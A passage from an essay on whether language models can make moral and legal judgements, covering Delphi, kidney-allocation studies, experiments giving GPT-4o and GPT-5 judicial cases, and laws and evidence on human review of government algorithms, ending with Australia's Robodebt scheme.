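In 2021 the computer scientist Liwei Jiang and colleagues released Delphi, a language model that gave a moral verdict on almost any situation a user typed in. They trained it on short descriptions of situations paired with people's judgements. Much of this material came from Reddit, including a forum called "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong.

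Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, object that Delphi's developers treated popular opinion as moral knowledge. Three paid online workers judged whether a verdict was plausible, and the majority's answer counted as correct. Suppose two of the three think Ruth should have reported her move, and the third, who once worked in a refuge, knows why she didn't. The vote discards that reason, which is what the office most needed to hear. Talat and colleagues add that moral views change because people argue against accepted opinion, so a record of opinion at one moment cannot replace the argument. Jiang and colleagues said they were only describing people's views, but a system that tells a user "you shouldn't" is giving an instruction. Delphi gave that answer about drinking coffee if you are Mormon, and it called drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", as though religious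 rules, medical advice and morality were the same thing.

These are good objections to Delphi, but they concern what its developers counted as a right answer. Developers could instead train a model on the reasons people give, including those of a minority. Talat and colleagues also object that Delphi was given only a snippet of text. "Leaving an old address on a benefit claim" omits everything that matters about Ruth, but a current language model can read her whole file. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper, but a caseworker who works from paper has the same problem.

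### What people weigh when they allocate a kidney

A model of moral judgement can also fail because its formula has the wrong mathematical form. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public in 2024 about which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in the years of life they would gain, number of dependents, weight, hours they would work afterwards, time on the waiting list and past serious crimes. Earlier researchers had usually modelled such choices with a linear formula, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results.

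Many participants did not reason that way. One thought that a child losing a parent was so bad that it hardly mattered whether there were one or two children. A linear formula cannot represent this view because it adds the same number of points for each child, and the view requires many points for the first child and about zero for the second. Other participants counted dependents only if the children, or the patient, were young. Some counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

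Developers can handle all of this by adding a yes-or-no column for having children, a threshold for waiting time and a few interaction terms. A participant who put years of life first, and considered dependents only when the years were close, is a harder case. Suppose "close" means within five years, and three patients need a kidney.

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 2 |
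| Ben | 14 | 1 |
| Carla | 18 | 0 |

Anna and Ben are close, so Anna wins on dependents. Ben and Carla are also close, so Ben wins on dependents. But Anna and Carla are eight years apart, so Carla wins. No model that gives each patient a single score can reproduce these choices, however many columns of data it uses, because Anna's score would have to be higher than Ben's, Ben's higher than Carla's, and Carla's higher than Anna's.

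A hospital with one kidney to allocate would not want a model to reproduce every judgement people make, and this method cannot determine who should get the kidney. A model is therefore sometimes better for failing to match a person's judgements, but nobody can tell when without deciding which judgements are worth keeping. People also change their judgements. In one interview study, four of the 20 participants changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their decisions. One participant, P13, first said that working hours should not matter, then began to treat them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be.

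Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers should model each person separately, with formulas flexible enough to include thresholds and interactions. They doubt that hand-written decision rules would work, because too many would be needed, and they worry that neural networks would predict the choices without reasoning as people do. But they did not measure how often a linear formula would have predicted these participants' choices. Simple sums have often predicted better than experts, which shows that a formula can predict well even when its form is wrong. The participants also disagreed. In the two comparisons that all 20 saw, 14 chose the same patient in one and 12 did in the other, so even with a perfect model of each person, the hospital would still have to decide whose view should count.

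### A war-crimes appeal

Language models made it possible to test a machine on a full case file, with arguments on both sides. In 2016 the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 31 American federal judges a simulated appeal to test how closely they followed the law. Lawyers call judges formalists if they follow the legal rule whatever the result, and realists if fairness, policy or sympathy also influences their decisions. Spamann and Klöhn later gave the same appeal to 91 law students. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave it to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

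The appeal came from a real case. An international tribunal had convicted Momčilo Perišić, the head of the Yugoslav army's general staff, of aiding war crimes by supplying the Bosnian Serb forces. The legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had directed his help specifically at the crimes. Spamann and Klöhn varied two things:

- **The precedent.** Half the participants received an earlier ruling that this proof was unnecessary, which supported the conviction. The others received a ruling that it was necessary, which supported overturning it.
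- **The defendant.** Half read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission. The others read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse.

Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions. The percentages below follow from the differences between groups that they report.

| Precedent supports | Defendant | Judges upholding the conviction | Students | GPT-4o |
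|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Overturning | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Overturning | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The judges were more lenient to the sympathetic defendant, mostly in the version where precedent supported his conviction. Precedent made a significant difference to the students and to GPT-4o, but sympathy did not. Posner and Saran therefore call the model a competent formalist, which is a little generous because it still upheld the conviction in 38 of the 50 runs where precedent supported overturning it. They suggest it may have learned that appeal courts usually uphold convictions. GPT-4o also gave a different decision in 24 of 100 cases when they repeated the experiment with the same settings.

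The evidence about the judges is weaker still. The 31 judges were split into four groups of only about eight, and each judge had an hour. Overall, they upheld the conviction more often when the precedent was against it (86 per cent) than when the precedent favoured it (65 per cent), which no theory of judging predicts. Three judges voted to overturn although their written reasons supported the conviction, and Spamann and Klöhn corrected those votes. The two defendants also differed in nationality. If some judges were harder on Vuković because he was a Serb, the apparent effect of sympathy is partly an effect of prejudice.

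GPT-4o cited precedent in 99 per cent of its explanations and never discussed policy, while the judges cited precedent in 61 per cent of theirs and policy in 16 per cent. No explanation from any group mentioned sympathy, so a model trained on the judges' explanations would get no information about whatever made them lenient to Horvat.

### Trying to make the model decide like a judge

Posner and Saran then tried several ways of getting GPT-4o to behave more like the judges. When asked to predict how 25 judges would vote, it predicted 18 votes to uphold the conviction in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth, so neither the precedent nor the defendant made any real difference. When told that real judges often consider sympathy and that it should too, it mentioned Horvat's reconciliation work but dismissed it as irrelevant to his guilt, and the effect of precedent disappeared. Telling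 it to imagine that it was a participant in a social science experiment changed little.

Posner and Saran also gave GPT-4o *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a story by Lon Fuller in which trapped cavers kill and eat a companion, and five fictional judges disagree about whether they are guilty of murder. The model predicted that two of Fuller's judges would uphold Horvat's conviction, two would overturn it and one would not decide. But when they told it to apply each of the five judges' philosophies itself, it upheld the conviction every time. When applying legal realism, it used the realities of modern warfare to defend the result it had already reached as a formalist.

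The defendant's character significantly affected GPT-4o's verdict under only one instruction, which told it to act as a legal scholar assessing the trial court's decision. Posner and Saran count this as a move towards the judges. By their own description, however, the model agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, which is the opposite of what the judges did.

Posner and Saran then repeated the original test with six models from 2025. All except GPT-4.1 decided more like the students than the judges. Llama 4 Scout was more lenient to the sympathetic defendant, as was GPT-4.1 at one setting, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher to him at one setting. They suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the sympathetic details because it received summaries of the longest documents, whereas these three models received every document in full. But they also write that those details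 appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model tested, seems to have followed the precedent almost every time, which neither the students nor GPT-4o came close to doing. "More like the students" is therefore a misleading description of this model too. A judge who always followed the precedent would uphold the conviction 100, 100, 0 and 0 per cent of the time in the four rows of the table. On average, those rates differ from the judges' by about 58 percentage points and from the students' by about 35. Gemini 3 Pro's rates differed by similar amounts, 58 to 60 points from the judges' and 33 from the students'.

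### A car accident and a cap on damages

Because a war-crimes appeal is unusual, Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated an experiment with a more ordinary case. Daniel Klerman and Spamann had given it to 61 federal judges in 2017 and 2018. In the case, Beatrice Parker suffers serious injuries in a car that her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. A court has valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000, and the judge has to decide whether Nebraska or Kansas law applies. Under Nebraska law she would receive the full amount, and Rodgers would pay roughly half of it out of his own pocket. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000.

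Klerman and Spamann created eight versions of the case by varying three things. The court was in Wyoming or South Dakota. The accident happened in Kansas and both friends lived in Nebraska, or the reverse. Either Parker or Rodgers was the more sympathetic person, for instance a paramedic rather than a drug dealer.

Wyoming has a rule: the place of the accident determines which law governs. South Dakota has a standard instead, under which judges look for whichever state has the "most significant relationship" with the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took that to mean the state where both people lived. Posner and Saran ran GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, 25 times on each version. The table combines the versions that differed only in who was sympathetic.

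| Court | Accident | Shared home | Designated answer | Judges who chose it | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska, no cap | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas, cap | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas, cap | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska, no cap | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |

GPT-5 reached the designated answer in all 200 runs, and the judges reached it in 32 of 61 cases (52 per cent). Which party was more sympathetic had no significant effect on GPT-5 or the judges. The judges applied the cap in 10 of 30 cases when Rodgers was more sympathetic and in 9 of 31 when Parker was.

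Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, but older models did less well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92 per cent, GPT-4o 90, o4-mini 79, Llama 4 Maverick 75, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 only 50. GPT-4.1 applied the law of the friends' home state every time, so it was always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming.

GPT-4o's 21 mistakes resembled the judges'. All 21 came in South Dakota cases, and each let Parker avoid the cap. In seven, the model's answer gave Nebraska's lack of a cap as a reason for choosing that state's law. In 12, the model treated the friends as living in different states because Rodgers had moved after the accident, although only their homes at the time of the accident counted.

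### What counts as a mistake

The judges chose the designated answer in 77 per cent of Wyoming cases and 46 per cent of South Dakota cases. Judges may obey rules better than standards, but the gap could also reflect their views on which place should decide the case. Wyoming has a rule that favours the place of the accident, while South Dakota has a standard that favours the shared home. A judge who simply believed that the place of the accident ought to decide such cases would appear to follow the law in Wyoming but not in South Dakota. Researchers could separate the two effects by adding a state with a strict shared-home rule and another with a standard that points to the place of the accident.

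Posner and Saran also doubt that all the departures in South Dakota were errors. Under the legal summary that South Dakota follows, the shared home is only "likely" to be the state with the most significant relationship. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the rented car and all of Parker's medical treatment were there. That may be a reasonable use of the discretion a standard gives.

This point matters a great deal because 26 of the judges' 29 departures happened in South Dakota. If every answer there was defensible, the judges followed the law in 58 of 61 cases, or 95 per cent, and the gap between them and GPT-5 almost disappears. But in 14 of those 26 cases, the judge made the same mistake as GPT-4o about when to look at where the friends lived. If those 14 count as errors and the other 12 do not, the judges' score is 44 of 61, or 72 per cent. GPT-5 still does better, but by much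 less than in the headline figures.

Alternatively, the judges may have known the law and departed from it because they thought the cap unjust. Only 31 per cent of them applied the cap, whereas 46 per cent would have if all had given the designated answer. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind, and Kansas's own supreme court did so in 2019, after the experiment. Two judges in Wyoming openly relied on a public-policy exception to avoid the cap.

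But dislike of the cap cannot explain all the departures from the designated answer. Nine of the 28 judges whose designated answer included the cap applied it (32 per cent), as did 10 of the 33 whose designated answer did not include it (30 per cent). Those 10 took $500,000 from a badly injured woman when the designated law would have let her keep it. Some may have sincerely read the standard differently, but it is hard to see them as breaking the law for the sake of justice.

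### Three explanations, and an experiment to separate them

GPT-4o's results suggest that at least one model could recognise a moral consideration but not act on it. GPT-4o ignored Horvat's remorse when it took the role of a judge in Horvat's case, yet it could describe the moral grounds on which some of Fuller's judges would acquit Horvat. It also made all its mistakes in Parker's favour, and sometimes gave full compensation as a reason. Critics of machine judging could say that the models lack moral perception, and that GPT-4o ignored Horvat's remorse because it cannot recognise what matters about a person. GPT-5's results give this view some support, since it applied the cap to Parker in all 50 runs where South Dakota's standard pointed to Kansas, although the standard left some room to do otherwise.

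Posner and Saran think the better explanation is that models learn what they call the "official story" of law. Judges write opinions as if the law alone had determined the result, and textbooks repeat this. If a judge's real motive was sympathy, the opinion doesn't mention it. A model trained on such writing would learn to decide as judges claim to decide. This fits GPT-4o's performance as a legal realist, in which it changed its reasons but kept its conclusion. It fits the comparison between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 less well, because they presumably learned from much the same kind of legal writing, yet one gave the designated answer half the time and the other always did. Part of what looks like formalism may just be greater skill at applying a doctrine. Posner and Saran also mention a separate possible cause, that developers may have trained the models to respect the rule of law.

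A supporter of machine judging would say that the models were right to ignore sympathy. Horvat worked for reconciliation after the war, which has no bearing on whether he helped others commit crimes during it. That work might justify a shorter sentence, but the appeal was only about his guilt. Likewise, a claimant should not have to repay more because she is rude. Posner and Saran reject the idea that GPT-4o was the better judge, because it decided like the students, and few people think students would make better judges than professionals. This argument is weak because students can be right to ignore sympathy even if they would be worse judges overall, just as a student nurse can wash her hands more reliably than a surgeon without being qualified to operate.

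The experiments so far cannot show which of the three explanations is correct, because all three predict that the model will ignore the defendant's character in the war-crimes appeal. A better test would give a model several versions of the same file, with personal facts that ought to matter more in some versions than in others. The table shows what each explanation predicts for Ruth.

| Version of the file | Model lacks moral perception | Model learned the official story | Model ignores only what is irrelevant |
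|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth is charming and volunteers at a school; the rule has no exceptions | Repay | Repay | Repay |
| Ruth was hiding from a violent man; the rule accepts any "reasonable excuse" | Repay | Excuse | Excuse |
| Ruth was hiding; the rule has no exceptions, but its stated purpose is to stop people hiding a move for money | Repay | Repay | Excuse |
| Ruth was hiding; the question is what would be fair, whatever the rule | Repay | Excuse | Excuse |

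The third version is the most informative. A strict formalist would say that Ruth should repay in that case, so the result would show how the model decides without proving that it decides well. Judges and experienced caseworkers should read the same files for comparison. The researchers should invent details that no published case contains, so that the answer cannot be in the model's training data. They should also describe each situation in several ways, to test whether the model recognises more than the words "domestic violence".

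Another experiment could test whether models learn the official story from judges' written opinions, as Posner and Saran propose. Researchers could train one copy of a model on those opinions, and another on full case files and the decisions that followed, without the opinions. If only the second copy became more lenient to sympathetic defendants, that would support their explanation. Posner and Saran decided against such training because they thought that published opinions would not teach a model about sympathy, and that anything it learned from a single war-crimes case would probably not carry over to other cases.

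### What law professors prefer

If experts like a model's answers to questions with no single right answer, that can also show that the model has learned an unwritten standard. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) asked 16 American professors of contract law to write the kind of questions students bring to office hours. The researchers chose 40, split equally among facts about cases and statutes, explanations of doctrine, hypothetical cases and policy questions. The professors wrote short answers to some of them, and so did two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, the latter with access to the course textbook.

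The professors then compared pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the one they would rather give a student. They made 2,918 comparisons and never judged their own work. On average, they preferred the models' answers to their colleagues' 75 per cent of the time, and every professor did so at least 56 per cent of the time. They flagged 12 per cent of their colleagues' answers as harmful to students' learning, compared with 3.5 per cent of the models'.

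The models' advantage was almost as large for hypothetical cases, where Gemini won 74 per cent of the time, as for recalling cases and statutes, where it won 77 per cent. The professors agreed with each other most often about policy questions, which suggests that they shared a standard for good answers even where nobody had written one down. Longer answers tended to win, but length and other features of style did not explain the whole advantage. These results would be very surprising if machines could not learn an unwritten professional standard.

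The comparison was an easier test for the models than it may sound. The professors aimed to spend no more than three minutes on each answer and were asked not to look anything up. Only 16 of the 60 who taught from the textbook took part. They judged models from August 2025. Salinas and colleagues ranked newer models using another language model as the judge, which placed Claude Opus 4.7 first and all the human instructors last. More importantly, explaining contract law to a student is a different task from deciding whether Ruth must repay £2,000. The professors compared texts of about a hundred words, and their choices had no effect on anyone's money.

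### Good prose and good judgement

A majority of American federal judges use AI tools in some capacity, according to surveys that Posner cited in a lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School. The school also reports that the American Arbitration Association has developed a platform on which AI helps to resolve disputes. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models are not ready to interpret law for courts, partly because the models' answers can depend on irrelevant details.

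Their main example is a Florida divorce in which the wife's payment under a prenuptial agreement was based on how long the marriage had lasted when one spouse filed for divorce. She filed, withdrew the petition and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. An older OpenAI model had favoured the second filing by more than 100 to 1. Grimmelmann and colleagues asked a later version, GPT-3.5, the same question, and it favoured the first by more than 2 to 1. Its preference also changed with the wording of the sentence it was completing. When they offered it two options labelled A and B, it nearly always chose A, even after they swapped the contents.

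GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, and GPT-5's 200 identical results show that a newer one can be perfectly consistent on at least one legal question. GPT-5 gave the designated answer every time, even when Posner and Saran told it that it was in an experiment and pointed out which facts they had varied. This is closer to the predictability that Kieffaber assumed for an imaginary machine judge, but results on one well-defined problem are limited evidence. Posner and Saran cite a 2025 study in which some models, all older than GPT-5, contradicted themselves on up to half of the legal questions when researchers repeated them word for word. An office planning to use a model should therefore repeat Ruth's case with different names, word orders and levels of detail, and check whether the result changes.

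Grimmelman and colleagues' other objection would apply even to a perfectly consistent model. People trust a judge's opinion because they assume that someone reasoned from the evidence and the law to the conclusion. A language model can write a persuasive opinion without doing that, so good legal prose is no longer a sign of good legal reasoning. This is a serious problem for Salinas and colleagues' method and for Volokh's opinion-writing competitions, but less so for experiments like Posner and Saran's. Posner and Saran changed the facts and the law to see whether the decision changed, which tests what the decision depends on rather than how well the opinion reads. The same method reveals when human judges' opinions leave out what influenced their decisions, as the opinions about Horvat apparently did.

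Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, criticise the hope that language models will make legal interpretation objective. Judge Newsom suggested that a model trained on a large amount of everyday language could help to establish what a word ordinarily means. Pruss and Allen reply that someone has to choose which context to give the model, and that this choice is about values. Under Hart's ban on vehicles in the park, a pushchair may count as a vehicle if the model is given only a dictionary, but probably not if it is also given the purpose of the ban. If every judge used the same model and instructions, their answers might become more consistent. But Pruss and Allen argue that the discretion would only move to whoever chose the training data and wrote the instructions, where the public could see it less easily.

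They also deny that a court should adopt most people's understanding of a law, even if a model could predict it exactly. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination because of sex. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that the ban protects gay and transgender employees. Justice Samuel Alito objected that hardly any American would have read it that way in 1964. He was probably right, but the majority of the court did not believe that this settled what the statute required.

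The objection to Delphi still applies here, even though models have improved since. "Reasonable excuse" does not mean "an excuse that most people would accept". If most people believe that claimants should report every move, a model that predicts public opinion perfectly will classify Ruth as having no reasonable excuse. The office could instead instruct a model to apply the purpose of the rule and the reasons given in earlier waivers. Those instructions would probably serve Ruth better, but a person would have to choose them and defend the choice.

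## What the law asks of human reviewers, and what they add

Several legal systems rely on a human reviewer to notice when a model's instructions lead to the wrong result in a case like Ruth's. The rules differ on when people are entitled to a reviewer and what the reviewer must be able to do, but all rest on the assumption that a person will supply judgement the model lacks. Researchers have tested that assumption in courts, child-protection offices and laboratories, with mixed results.

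### The European rules

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for people or affect them about as seriously. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises them. In the first two cases, people can ask for human intervention, give their own account and contest the result. When a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not require human review to be one of them. Benefits offices will usually depend on such a law, so a claimant may have a weaker right to a human reviewer than a bank's customer.

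Under 2018 guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, an office cannot avoid Article 22 by having a clerk approve every score. Oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" (quoted in Green, 2022, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*). The reviewer needs the competence and authority to change the result and must weigh all the relevant information.

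The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's step had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have owed her no explanation under Article 22, and the lender could not have given one because it did not know how the score worked.

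By the same reasoning, if caseworkers in an EU benefits office hardly ever depart from a model's score, the score may count as the decision, even if a caseworker signs the letter. The court gave no figure for how often they would have to depart from it to avoid this. It is also unclear whether opening an investigation, as opposed to stopping payments, affects a claimant seriously enough for Article 22 to apply.

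In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, the member states' first compromise text dropped the proposal. A later explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a version that keeps the prohibition but makes the contract exception easier to use. Under this version, a bank could rely on the exception even if a human could have made the same decision.

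The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament still had no position four days later (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Negotiations cannot start until Parliament has a position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the original Article 22 still applies.

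The EU's AI Act regulates the design of the system instead. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the supplier of a high-risk system must make it possible for the people overseeing it to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- interpret its output correctly;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
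- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it at all;
- stop it safely.

High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but they were postponed by an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules will now apply to benefits systems from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

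Article 14 gives overseers the means to override a system, but it does not require anyone to look at each decision. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also criticises how the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between suppliers and the organisations that use their systems. It argues that the focus on suppliers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a supplier that adds an on-screen warning still cannot give a caseworker more than five minutes to read a file.

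### Britain, Wisconsin and Kerala

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but it has since loosened Article 22. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, fully automated decisions are generally allowed unless they rely on especially sensitive data, such as health records. An office that makes a significant decision this way has to tell the person, let her give her side and contest the result, and have a human intervene if she asks. The Act treats a decision as fully automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement", a test that the EU has mostly left to guidance rather than statute. If Ruth's office is in Britain, it may therefore let a model decide first, and she will get a human reviewer only if she knows to ask for one.

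In American criminal courts, a judge already makes the final decision, so the dispute is over how much a score may influence it. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS risk scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court upheld the sentence but ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing the scores must include a warning about the tool's limits, including doubts about its treatment of minorities.

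Green finds this reasoning circular. If a score may only accompany a sentence that the judge would have imposed anyway, there is no reason to use it. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. The court did let judges use scores for other purposes, such as choosing conditions of probation. But it also let them use scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison, which is hard to distinguish from using scores to decide who goes to prison.

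The High Court of Kerala, in India, set a stricter rule in a policy it issued to the state's district courts in July 2025. Judges may use approved AI tools for limited purposes, but not to arrive at findings, relief or a judgment, and they have to check what the tools produce. Kerala judges are therefore supposed to make decisions themselves rather than review a machine's. This rule is harder to follow in practice, because a judge who reads an AI summary before the file may get their first idea of which facts matter from the summary.

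### The case against relying on oversight

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other official texts on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasise officials' discretion, and seven require oversight to be meaningful. Green argues that all three approaches fail because people cannot provide the oversight the policies rely on.

One reason is automation bias. A caseworker may miss an obvious problem because the system raised no alert, or open an investigation because it raised one, even though a letter explains everything. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were. According to Green, training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and explaining a system's output can make people trust the system more even when it is wrong.

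A score can also change what people think about. In experiments with simulated cases, judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to risk, compared with other considerations, after seeing a risk assessment, without realising it. If Ruth's file opens with a 0.3 probability of overpayment, her caseworker may concentrate on whether the office paid her too much and give less thought to whether a home visit is safe. This effect undermines the main reason for having a reviewer, which is to consider what the model leaves out.

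Green's other objection is that oversight policies make bad systems look acceptable and shift the blame for them. Junior staff take the blame when such a system fails, even though the agency takes the credit when it works. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, then called it a mere "second opinion" when people criticised it.

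Green would make agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that staff can oversee it as proposed, and would require public review and approval. If an algorithm ignores something essential, Green wants the agency to fix it or stop using it rather than rely on overrides. This is good advice for considerations the agency already knows about, but less helpful for those nobody has thought of, because the agency will not know that anything needs fixing. Abandoning the algorithm also leaves decisions to unaided officials, who did worse than the algorithm in the New York bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues.

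### Judges and caseworkers who see a score

Many of the experiments Green cites on overrides asked online workers to predict an outcome, so studies of real officials are more informative. In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores for people convicted of non-violent crimes, hoping to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

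This was partly because judges were lenient to young defendants, whose age gave them high risk scores. Overriding the scores was a mistake if the only aim was to prevent crime, but not if the judges considered young people less culpable.

Kentucky's overrides are harder to defend. A 2011 law made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but let judges override it. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Stevenson had found earlier that the law increased releases only slightly, and that the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits.

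Averages can hide large differences between reviewers. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang assessed bail judges individually. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made overrides no better than random ones. The other 10 per cent outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm did not have, and to overreact less to striking events.

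An office could therefore measure its caseworkers and give the best ones more freedom, but it would need a lot of data to identify them. If 50 caseworkers each made 20 overrides by guessing, each would have about a 6 per cent chance of getting at least 14 right, so around three of the 50 would appear skilled.

Judges sometimes make better decisions than the model would. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the results of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores defendants on nine facts about their age and record. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) found that seeing the results did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about cash bail. Following the tool alone would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge made with or without it. The tool is a simple points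 system, which is easier to outperform than the algorithm in the New York study.

The most encouraging evidence about human reviewers comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-protection hotline staff use a score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a software fault produced some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where a supervisor had to approve the override. The staff knew what the caller had alleged and could look up the family's records, so they had grounds to doubt a score that did not match that information.

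Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied the same hotline in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. They estimated that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent disparity between the county's investigation rates for reports about Black and white children. The staff's decisions reduced it to 9 per cent. This shows that officials can counteract a model's bias as well as add their own, although a smaller disparity does not prove that the staff chose the right families to investigate.

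### Whether people and models do better together

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, usually considered a small effect. It came mainly from decision-making tasks, while combinations did comparatively well at creating content.

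Two of the experiments show why results vary. When people tried to identify fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Across the studies, adding AI tended to help when people were better at the task, and adding people tended to hurt when the AI was better. People who are good at a task can probably also tell when a machine has got it wrong.

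This is a problem for offices that buy a model because it is more accurate than their staff and then ask the same staff to correct it. Green similarly argues that judging the quality of a prediction can be harder than making one.

Language models have not removed the problem. In a trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, and those with only their usual resources scored 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one would probably outscore doctors on written cases by a wider margin unless they were better at using it.

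These results are strong evidence against paying someone to give a second opinion on the same file, but weaker evidence against a reviewer who can find out more. The doctors could not examine a patient, whereas a caseworker can phone Ruth. The experiments also used tasks whose answers researchers could mark right or wrong, so they do not measure how well people decide whether to forgive a debt.

### What Robodebt removed

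Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an office stops gathering further information about individual cases. Australian benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight, but the scheme relied on tax records that gave income over longer periods, often a year. Before the scheme, compliance officers investigated mismatches between tax and benefit records, and could ask employers for payslips. They handled about 20,000 cases a year, whereas by late 2016 an automated system was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

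The letters asked people to confirm or explain their income, sometimes from several years earlier. If they didn't reply, or had no payslips, the software spread the income evenly over the period and calculated a debt. Claimants had to establish the facts themselves, which had been the officer's job. Some letters went to addresses that people had left, so they never had a chance to answer. A letter to somebody like Ruth would have gone to the man she was hiding from.

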